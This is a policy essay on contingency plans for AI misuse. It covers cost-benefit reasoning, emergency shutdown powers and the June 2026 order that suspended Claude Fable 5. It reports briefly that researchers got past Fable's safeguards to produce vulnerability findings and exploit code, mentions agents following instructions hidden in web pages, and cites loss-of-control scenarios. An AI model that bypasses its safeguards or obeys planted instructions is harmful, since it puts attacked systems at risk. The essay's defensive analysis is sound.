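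In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes can itself create a fat tail, because a limited record can't rule out outcomes much worse than any in it. If each remaining dollar also becomes more and more valuable as a society approaches ruin, the expected loss can grow without limit. The result of a cost-benefit analysis then depends on the largest loss the analyst considers. For example, adding a $100 trillion row to the right-hand column would add $16 billion and more than double the total.

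William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions. Nobody can follow it literally, because it would justify spending everything on a single danger. The more modest lesson is that a budget based on the most likely loss will probably be too small.

### Choosing measures without a reliable forecast

If p and L are this uncertain, a planner can look for measures that work acceptably across many possible futures. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making, which tests each candidate policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. Mengesha argues that the usual alternative, agreeing on a forecast and then acting on it, leads either to gridlock, when people can't agree, or to overconfidence, when they agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

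An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A government can spend its budget on better safeguards for commercial models, or on fixing software flaws and detecting disease outbreaks. The table shows the share of harm each choice would prevent, assuming that half the money has half the effect.

| Spending | Attacker uses a commercial model | Attacker uses an open-weight model | Ordinary cyberattack or natural pandemic |
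|---|---|---|---|
| All on commercial safeguards | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| All on software fixes and disease detection | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half on each | 39% | 13% | 13% |

Someone who is 70% sure that the threat will come through commercial models would put everything into safeguards, which would avert 42% of the harm on average, compared with 31% for the split. If the true probability is only 30%, safeguards alone would avert 18% and the split 20%. The split isn't the best choice under either forecast, but it averts some harm whether or not the threat comes through commercial models.

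The method still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose which futures to test and which outcomes count as acceptable. For example, a planner who leaves out open-weight models will conclude that commercial safeguards are robust.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply a similar idea to institutions. They want governments to build expertise, gain access to information and acquire flexible legal powers now, then decide how strictly to regulate once they know more. Their main argument is that institutions take time to build. If a response team takes two years and the catastrophe comes after one, r is close to zero no matter how much money is available by then. They say taxpayers would bear the costs and AI companies would face only negligible burdens. The claim about companies may be optimistic, since their recommendations include preparing for mandatory government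 testing.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by a vast loss can seem to justify almost anything. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely the man thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

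Winter and Bullock come close to this reasoning when they write that the stakes justify the cost to governments of "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds." Under the starting assumptions, a plan that averts 1% of the loss is worth $100 million a year, so it would be a bad purchase at $5 billion, even though it improves the odds.

But a yearly chance of 0.1% is much higher than the mugger's. It comes to nearly 10% over a century, and the nuclear industry already designs against accidents that are ten times less likely per reactor. The comparison becomes fair when someone keeps raising L, perhaps to human extinction, to make up for having no evidence about p. One way to guard against this is to limit L to losses with some historical precedent and see whether the plan is still worth buying. If L is $1 trillion, well below the human cost of COVID-19 on the valuation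 above, the plan in the starting example is worth $200 million a year. That would still justify a $100 million programme, but not a $2 billion one.

### The costs of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. He points out that precautions create dangers of their own. Delaying a drug prevents some side effects but leaves patients untreated. A principle that forbids every risk would therefore forbid both acting and doing nothing. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, and they share Koonin's worry about losing ground to countries with less oversight.

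This is a good objection to counting only the plan's benefits. Suppose the plan lets officials take a model offline, and they do so by mistake once every five years. If each mistake costs hospitals and businesses $5 billion, the average cost is $1 billion a year, half the plan's value in the starting example. Misusing the power for political ends would do further harm.

Sunstein's argument is weaker against preparation that restricts nobody. A trained response team or a stock of protective equipment costs money but doesn't delay a drug or block research. Sunstein has also defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as governments also consider what the precautions cost.

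### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when something else will soften the consequences. A good contingency plan could make legislators less willing to pass strict rules. A developer might also argue that it can safely publish a model's weights because hospitals are now better protected.

A plan that averts a fraction r of the loss leaves 1 − r of it. If the plan also causes p to rise to p′, the public is worse off than with no plan when:

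p′ × (1 − r) > p

If r is 20%, the plan becomes harmful when it makes failure more than 25% more likely. A plan that averts half the loss becomes harmful only when it more than doubles the probability of failure. A smaller increase in that probability is therefore enough to cancel out the benefit of a modest plan, although modest plans also give people less reason to relax.

Developers are more tempted than governments because they profit from a release while most of the damage falls on others. Mengesha regards Anthropic's clause about competitors with weaker safeguards as a relaxation of its commitments, and a developer could similarly use society's resilience as an excuse to relax its own.

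The argument is sometimes sound, however. If defenders have already fixed the flaws that a model can find, publishing the model is less dangerous, and Toner's adaptation buffer relies on this. But it is hard to tell real protection from promised protection. A regulator could disregard a plan in release decisions until independent exercises had shown that it worked. It could also make developers pay part of the cost of responding to misuse, so they would gain less from taking the risk.

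### Spending on prevention instead

Stopping an attack is better than cleaning up after one, and Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. But that comparison applies to the budget as a whole, and a government with more money to spend has to ask what the next $100 million would achieve.

Suppose that governments and companies already spend heavily on prevention, and that another $100 million a year would reduce p from 0.1% to 0.099%. With no plan in place, that would avoid $100 million in expected losses, so it would break even. If the same money bought an initial response capability that averts 2% of the loss, it would avoid $200 million. With different numbers, prevention could be the better use of the money. But the first dollars spent on a neglected problem often achieve more than additional dollars spent on a well-funded one, and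 Mengesha finds that AI governance concentrates heavily on prevention.

Spending on response also protects people when prevention fails. Preventive measures can fail together and can't recall a published model, but a hospital's backup system works even if an evaluator missed a dangerous ability.

The strongest argument for prevention is that some harm can't be undone. Even an excellent response to a biological attack would come too late for the first victims, which limits r. If r can't be much more than a few percent for the worst attacks, most of the money should go to stopping them.

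### Measures that pay for themselves

Some preparations are worth buying even if AI misuse never causes a catastrophe, because they also protect against ordinary cyberattacks and natural pandemics. The arguments about p matter much less for these measures.

WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world about $8 billion, according to figures that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. If an attack of this size happens once a decade on average, a programme that prevents a tenth of the damage by getting such fixes installed sooner is worth about $80 million a year, even without counting any damage from AI misuse.

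The case is stronger for pandemics because the losses are much larger. If a natural pandemic costing $10 trillion has a 1% chance of starting each year, a disease-detection system that averts 1% of the damage is worth $1 billion a year. The system might also help against an engineered virus, which would add to its value.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab partly follows this logic. It is meant both to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

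Other parts of a plan, such as a legal power to halt a dangerous model or a team trained to investigate one, are valuable mainly if something goes wrong with AI. Supporters have to justify these parts with the original formula, though many are fairly cheap. A sensible order is to start with the measures that pay for themselves, then add inexpensive AI-specific ones, and demand much better evidence before paying for anything expensive that is useful only against AI misuse.

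### Why preparation is undersupplied

Nobody may be willing to pay for a plan even when it is worth far more than it costs. Mengesha explains this as a public-goods problem, because the benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on the few who must slow down development or pay for capacity that sits idle.

Suppose a plan costs $500 million a year and provides $2 billion a year in benefits, shared equally among 20 countries. Each country's share is $100 million. A country that paid for the whole plan would lose $400 million a year, so none will do it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $25 million and gain $75 million overall, but each would gain more if the other 19 paid. AI companies have a similar problem, since a developer that pays for resilience also protects its competitors' customers.

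Mengesha adds reasons specific to AI companies. Being first to market brings them customers, while the benefits of resilience go mostly to other people. A company that commits to a clear trigger for emergency action also loses room to negotiate with regulators. Setting the trigger is difficult because false alarms damage credibility and missed warnings let harm build up. Even a good warning system decays if nobody keeps paying for staff and data.

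Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which groups had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When players didn't know the threshold for disaster, their contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. The comparison is plausible because nobody knows which AI capability would be the equivalent threshold, but a game played for small sums is limited evidence about governments. The £200 million promised to the British lab also suggests that companies will sometimes pay for a shared benefit, at least when a government contributes and the public can see who gave. Mengesha's remedy is for companies and governments to file their emergency plans in a common registry.

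### Rules that followed disasters

Past disasters give another reason to expect too little preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. In both cases, experts had understood the risks beforehand, but it took a disaster to make action politically possible.

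A disaster doesn't guarantee good rules. WannaCry led Britain to centralize its response to cyberattacks but produced very little international governance, because no institution had the authority to create it or a plan for doing so. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization used its emergency procedures, yet countries acted independently. An existing institution therefore seems to help only if governments are willing to act through it.

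These cases can't prove that disasters are necessary for new rules. All three are crises, and anyone who starts with crises will naturally find rules that followed them. Some rules also came first. The 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there, and California passed SB 53 without an AI catastrophe to prompt it. Still, rules follow disasters often enough that a government shouldn't count on binding international rules arriving before the first serious failure.

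Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that institutions, technical experts and draft agreements should be ready before a crisis, because the political opportunity afterwards may be short. Central banks and finance ministries could act quickly in 2008 because they already existed. In 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their own computers as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them in time. Drafting an agreement in advance costs comparatively little. Under the starting assumptions, it would be worth $10 million a year if it averted one-thousandth of the loss.

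## Emergency powers and stopping a dangerous model

The first half of a contingency plan deals with the model and the person misusing it. Somebody has to notice that regulation has failed, confirm it, decide what to do, stop the misuse, and eventually end the emergency. (Restoring hospitals, banks and other services after an attack is a separate job.)

### Five steps and who can take them

| Step | What it needs | Who can do it today | What is missing |
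|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Signs such as a new jailbreak, stolen weights, suspicious accounts or an attack on a victim | Developers, outside researchers, police, victims | A duty to report misuse before anyone is hurt, and one office that receives every report |
| Confirm | Fast tests of how much the model helps and whether other models help as much | Developers; government testers, if the developer cooperates | An agreed scale of severity and a deadline |
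| Decide | Legal power to order a halt | US Commerce Department, through a disputed use of export law; European Commission, for the EU market; courts | An American law written for the purpose, with stated criteria |
| Stop | Control over accounts, the model or the hardware | Developers and cloud companies | Any way to recall published weights |
| End | Evidence that the danger has passed | Whoever gave the order | Conditions for restoring access, set in advance |

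Most warning signs reach the developer first, because it can see what its customers ask for. Governments mostly learn what a developer or an outside researcher chooses to tell them. A report by the think tank CNAS (2025) calls its chapter on AI risk management "A Public Problem in Private Hands".

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to act. Under the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The United States has no equivalent statute.

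Switching off a hosted model is the quickest step. Suppose somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, and the number of people using it doubles every day. The developer takes four days to notice, three to confirm the problem and two to reach a decision, then shuts off access in an hour. More than 99% of the delay comes before the shutdown, so a faster off switch would barely help. Saving two days on the earlier steps would reduce the number of people using the jailbreak at shutdown by three-quarters.

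### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government went through something like this sequence without a plan. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that defend important software and infrastructure.

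Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government heard about the findings within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, refused to confirm that report to Congress and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

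Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

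Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order restricted access by foreigners and the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. It left its older models running. The restriction covered people abroad, foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and a customer's location or credit card doesn't reveal citizenship. Even a fairly good check would have been legally dangerous. If 100 million foreigners had tried to use a model and the check had wrongly admitted 1% of them, a million people would have got access without a licence.

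Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger justified the government's actions. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said it had been unwilling to address the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

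Anthropic's account is much more detailed than anything the government published, but it comes from the party with the most to lose. Government testers could have settled the dispute. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

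### How the order ended

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act. They also asked who could restore access and on what criteria.

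Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, but did not exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore became available again first, despite its weaker safeguards. This made some sense because officials knew who would be using it.

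On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) confirms the dates. The order had lasted 18 days, and the public got Fable back on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

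Kessler answered some of the House members' questions when he testified in July. He said his bureau had not assessed the model because that work belonged to the department's AI testing centre. Officials had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, because this kind of letter doesn't require it. But neither the letter nor the testimony set a standard that another developer could use to predict whether its model would be next.

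The government used a gentler method for the next major release. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, though it said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Holding back a new model is less disruptive than withdrawing one that people already depend on.

### The disputed legal basis

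Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to an AI model that customers use over the internet was new.

A customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model, so this use may not count as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power. Lutnick had cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his order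 covered every foreigner.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that officials could argue that access amounts to an export because a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by distillation. This argument is hard to sustain because export rules for software generally don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts informational materials, so it isn't clear that it would have worked either.

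A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic complied with the order. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", and that threat may be enough to make a company comply if it wants good relations with the government. But the threat is a poor basis for an emergency plan, because a less cooperative company could ask a judge to block the order on the first day.

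### How much evidence a shutdown needs

Waiting for certainty can make a shutdown useless, but acting on every rumour would make AI services unreliable. A simple calculation helps to find the middle. Let a be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm it would cause, and s the share of that harm that a shutdown would prevent. If the shutdown costs k a day and lasts d days, it is worth ordering when:

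a × H × s > k × d

Suppose that H is $10 billion and k is $50 million. The table shows how likely the threat must be to justify a shutdown, assuming for simplicity that a short one prevents as much harm as a long one. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of harm the shutdown prevents | 3-day shutdown | 18-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 30% | Not worthwhile even if the threat is certain |

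A three-day halt can therefore rest on much weaker evidence than one that lasts for weeks, so it makes sense to require more evidence for each extension. A halt is also harder to justify when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, because s is then low. If Anthropic's tests were right, s was close to zero for the flaw Amazon found, and no plausible estimate of the harm would have justified 18 days offline.

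In June, there was no agreed way to make that judgement. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. *Capability gain* is how much further the jailbreak takes a user than existing tools, including weaker models. *Breadth* is how many kinds of attack it helps with. *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill an attacker needs to use it, and *discoverability* is how easy it is to find. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to disable a power grid, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

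Anthropic wants the scale to give developers and governments a common language. The criteria are sensible, and one of them, capability gain, addresses the question that the June order left open. But a developer shouldn't be the only one scoring flaws in its own product, because a low score lets it keep selling the product. The power grid example also suits hacking better than biology. Once someone has used a model's advice to release a virus, disabling the model won't stop the virus, so a biological trigger has to be based on what the model can do, without waiting for proof that anyone has used it to do harm.

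### Stopping misuse of different kinds of model

A company that hosts a model can respond to an attack in several ways. The narrowest is to close the attacker's account. The company can also block the technique the attacker used, restrict a sensitive subject to vetted customers, or switch off the whole model. In June, Lutnick's order led straight to a full shutdown, though the eventual solution was a new classifier aimed at one technique.

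A hosted model may also be available outside the developer's own website. Fable ran on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other companies had built it into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models through another platform. An emergency order that named only the developer could fail to cover these other services and products.

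Before closing an attacker's account, the developer should save the account's records, because investigators need to know what the attacker learned and whom he planned to target. For Fable, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. An investigation that began six weeks after an attack might find that the data had been deleted.

Closing accounts works less well when the attacker uses several models. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial organizations, a hacker allegedly used Chinese-developed AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where he could sell it, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic could have closed his account at that point, but this would not have prevented the theft.

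Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Websites that host the files can delete them, which makes the model harder to find but does nothing about existing copies. Cloud companies can refuse to run it, which could be quite effective against a model as large as Kimi K3, but not against one that fits on a gaming computer. A customer can also disguise the model by renaming the files before uploading them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate developers, so they don't let officials order a cloud company to act.

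If a model is stolen, switching off the developer's copy would leave the thief as one of the few people able to use the model. The developer would do better to keep it available to trusted defenders, who could use it to find the flaws the thief is likely to exploit.

| Response | Hosted model | Published weights | Privately held stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the attacker's account | Works until he opens another or switches models | No effect | No effect |
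| Improve the safeguards | Protects every service running the updated version | Affects only people who choose the new version | No effect |
| Switch the model off | Stops everyone | Impossible | Stops only legitimate users |
| Delete download pages | Not relevant | Slows new users | Useful only if the thief posts the files |
| Refuse cloud hardware | Stops resale through that cloud | Hinders use of the largest models | Hinders a thief without enough chips |
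| Warn likely victims | Useful | Often the main option left | Often the main option left |

The measure in the last row also requires preparation. Officials need a current list of contacts at hospitals, banks and power companies, and a way to describe the threat without showing other attackers how to carry out the attack.

### The harm a shutdown can do

A shutdown takes the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Approved organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix software flaws lost it along with everyone else, while criminals who used other models could carry on. Allied countries' cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

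Businesses can also depend on a model without knowing it. A company might buy customer-service software that automatically uses the newest version of Claude, and find out only when the model is shut down and the software stops working. Greenberg Traurig recommended that companies list every product that uses a frontier model, prepare to switch to another, and check before switching that the replacement meets their contracts and industry rules. A hospital might need days to test a substitute that an online shop could adopt in minutes.

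According to the Congressional Research Service, the sudden loss of the two models reportedly renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. If those efforts succeed, a future American shutdown order will affect fewer of the world's users.

The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. A researcher who finds a minor jailbreak might keep quiet if millions of people would likely lose a product as a result, or if the developer might blame him. A competitor might exaggerate a flaw to get a rival's model withdrawn. Both problems shrink if officials score a report for severity before acting on it, and if the usual response to a minor flaw is a repair.

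Poor information makes broad shutdowns more likely. Japan's AI safety institute warns that an organization that can't tell how far an incident extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it couldn't separate the users covered by the order from the rest. Developers could verify the identities of hospitals, network defenders and other essential users in advance. Lutnick's list of approved organizations came two weeks into the shutdown, and a list drawn up beforehand could have kept the most important users connected from the first evening.

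### Federal guidance for agents and the missing part on misuse

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or evaluate AI agents.

The guidance excludes most misuse because it applies only to "uninstructed" actions. The National Law Review explains that an action doesn't qualify if the operator or "any adversarial source" directed it. The guidance covers an agent that breaks into a supplier's network when a company has told it to test the company's own website, but not an agent that a criminal has told to break in. An action also counts as instructed if it follows a hidden instruction that an outsider planted in a web page.

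Much of the advice would still help. The agencies tell companies to build ways to stop agents quickly, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, cancel any passwords an agent has obtained, and notify everyone whose systems it entered. They also recommend testing the repaired controls before restarting, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether they would have caught it. A company could do the same after a jailbreak, roughly as Anthropic did when it tested its new classifier against Amazon's technique.

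NIST may eventually issue guidance on responding to AI misuse. According to MeriTalk, it plans to update its main guide to computer incidents with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions. The plan has no deadlines and grew out of a workshop with more than 400 participants. They warned that automated attacks may move faster than people can respond, and noted a conflict between keeping users' prompts as evidence and protecting the private information in them. Such guidance would serve an aim already set in the federal AI Action Plan, which calls for building AI into existing incident-response doctrine (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

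An earlier RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also concentrated on loss of control. It found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate a problem, and containment might fail if an AI system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed. The study recommends shared criteria for detection, regular exercises, mandatory reporting and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

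The recommendations on escalation and exercises apply to misuse almost unchanged, because a company needs to know whom to call in both cases. Detection differs because evidence that a model deceives its developer is little help in determining whether a customer is planning an attack. Signs of a planned attack may appear only in the customer's requests or be known only to the police. Misuse is easier to contain in that the model doesn't resist shutdown and the police can arrest the criminal, but harder in that the criminal can move to another company's model within minutes. Stopping one model may therefore not stop the attack.

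### Company exercises and a registry of plans

Executives at leading AI companies have been privately rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, according to an Axios report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to twelve months. This is an impression from unnamed people, not a calculated forecast.

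OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the exercises to the continuity planning many large companies do. But the planning Axios describes is mainly political. The companies expect a public backlash and want to educate members of Congress before it comes, to influence the laws that follow.

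Political planning does little for the people under attack, though it is reasonable for a company whose product might be banned. A more useful exercise would put a developer, a cloud company, a bank and the police on a call on a Friday evening and tell them that someone is using a jailbroken model to attack the bank. Within an hour, they would probably discover which phone numbers were out of date and who lacked the authority to act.

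Mengesha's proposed registry would collect if-then plans, which state what a company or government will do if a particular event happens. One entry might read: "If government testers reproduce a universal jailbreak for biology, we will limit biology answers to vetted users within six hours."

A registry would be most valuable for exposing plans that conflict. Suppose company A plans to move its hospital customers to company B's model in an emergency, and company B plans to move its hospital customers to company A's. Each plan works if only one model fails, but if the same jailbreak defeats both, the hospitals have no backup. Neither company could discover this from its own plan, but an official who read both would notice it.

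However, a company might not follow the plan it files, so a regulator could check after each incident whether the company had done what it promised. Attackers could also study the details of a plan, so the registry could publish the conditions and deadlines but keep the technical measures confidential.

The registry would be incomplete without foreign developers, especially the Chinese makers of open-weight models. An American official who learns that criminals are using a Chinese model needs a named counterpart in Beijing who can contact its developer, and a Chinese official worried about an American model needs the same in Washington. The two governments could exchange phone numbers and agree on what counts as an emergency without giving up any computing power or revealing secrets. They could also practise with an invented case before they had to trust each other in a real emergency.

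### Shutdown powers in the new proposals

The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 include emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI models. The SAFE AI Act, as outlined, would create a similar federal power. Either would give an emergency order a firmer legal basis than the one Lutnick used, but neither proposal defines the condition that would permit officials to act.

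A vague trigger can cover dangers that legislators didn't predict. A precise definition might exclude the danger that occurs, as SB 53's definition of an incident seems to have excluded the attack on Hugging Face. But if nobody has said what evidence is enough, an official who shuts down a popular model by mistake has no defence, so he may wait too long. Developers also can't prepare the tests that would clear their models.

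The proposals also differ on who should decide whether to halt a model. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. This protects companies from a political decision but is slower, and a judge can't easily evaluate a jailbreak. An agency can act within hours but might misuse the power. A reasonable compromise is to let an agency order a short halt and require a judge's approval to extend it.

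The risk of abuse is real. In February 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August, a federal judge struck down one designation and found that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights. In September, an appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law.

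Lutnick gave no reasons for the June order and applied no published standard, so an outsider couldn't rule out that it continued this dispute, though the public record doesn't show that it did. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, has proposed limits on emergency powers over AI. An expiry date seems the most important in light of the Fable case. An order that runs "until further notice" requires the company to prove that its model is safe before the model can return, whereas an order that expires after a few days requires the government to show that the danger continues. Published reasons and a quick appeal would also help, although officials might have to keep some technical details secret.

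### A sample trigger

The draft below shows what a trigger for hosted models could look like. It is illustrative, and no government has adopted it.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | Someone is using the model, or could readily use it, to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model gives substantially more help than other widely available models |
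| Evidence for the first order | Government testers have reproduced the dangerous behaviour, or police or a victim have confirmed an attack that used it |
| Evidence for an extension | A second team, which had no part in the original finding, agrees that the condition is more likely than not to be true |
| Decision-maker | The head of one designated agency, on the written advice of its technical staff |
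| Scope | The narrowest measure that would stop the misuse, with continued access for essential users on a list prepared in advance |
| Time limit | 72 hours, after which a judge may allow extensions of up to 14 days each |
| Review | Reasons to the developer immediately, a public summary within a week, and an independent report within 60 days |
| End | Automatic expiry, or earlier if government testers confirm that a repair works |

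The severity figures come from SB 53. The evidence standard rises with the length of the order, as the calculation above suggests it should.

Under this rule, the Amazon report would probably not have led to a shutdown. Government testers might well have reproduced the behaviour, but they would also have compared Fable with other models. If they had got the same results as Anthropic, the condition for a shutdown would not have been met. They could still have asked the company to block the technique, which it eventually did.

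Suppose police arrest a man who has been trying to grow a dangerous virus, and find that he used a universal jailbreak on a commercial model. Testers reproduce the jailbreak that night and find that no other widely available model gives comparable help. The agency orders the developer to restrict biology answers to vetted laboratories, while everyone else keeps using the model for programming and other work. On the third day, a judge extends the order because a second team has confirmed the danger. The developer finishes a fix on the ninth day, the testers confirm that it works, and the restriction ends.

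The comparison with other models is the weakest part of the draft. If two models are equally dangerous, each developer could point to the other and neither model would qualify. The agency should be able to treat several models as a group and issue orders against all of them at once. If one of them has published weights, restricting the hosted models would achieve little, and the same evidence should instead trigger the calls to likely victims and cloud companies.

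The 72-hour limit is also demanding, because testers would have to be on call at weekends, with access to the model and a set of comparison models ready to run. If the 72 hours had started when Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday 12 June, they would have ended on Monday evening.

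## Limiting the damage when misuse succeeds

An emergency order can switch off a hosted model, but it can't recover copies of one that somebody has published or stolen. The second half of a contingency plan therefore assumes that a hostile person already has a capable model and will keep it. Governments, companies and hospitals can still make the model less useful to that person and limit the harm when misuse succeeds.

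### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Safeguards and access rules act on the first two stages. The paper calls measures that act on the last three *adaptation*, the term used in climate policy for preparing for a hotter world rather than cutting emissions.

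"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance by denying attackers something they need or by making punishment more likely. *Defence* stops an attempt from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the harm if it succeeds. The paper's examples include attacks on infrastructure but not biology, so the right-hand column below extends the framework to biology.

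| Step | Ransomware attack on a hospital | Release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Police forces cooperate across borders, so fewer criminals risk an attack | Companies that make DNA to order refuse suspicious customers |
| Defend | The hospital fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it | Respirators and clean indoor air prevent infections |
| Remedy | Staff work on paper and restore the records from backups | Health agencies find the outbreak, isolate cases, and treat and vaccinate people |

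Each step reduces a different factor in expected harm: the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm per success. If a country halved all three, expected harm would fall to an eighth. No measure would need to be nearly as reliable as a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

### Early access for defenders

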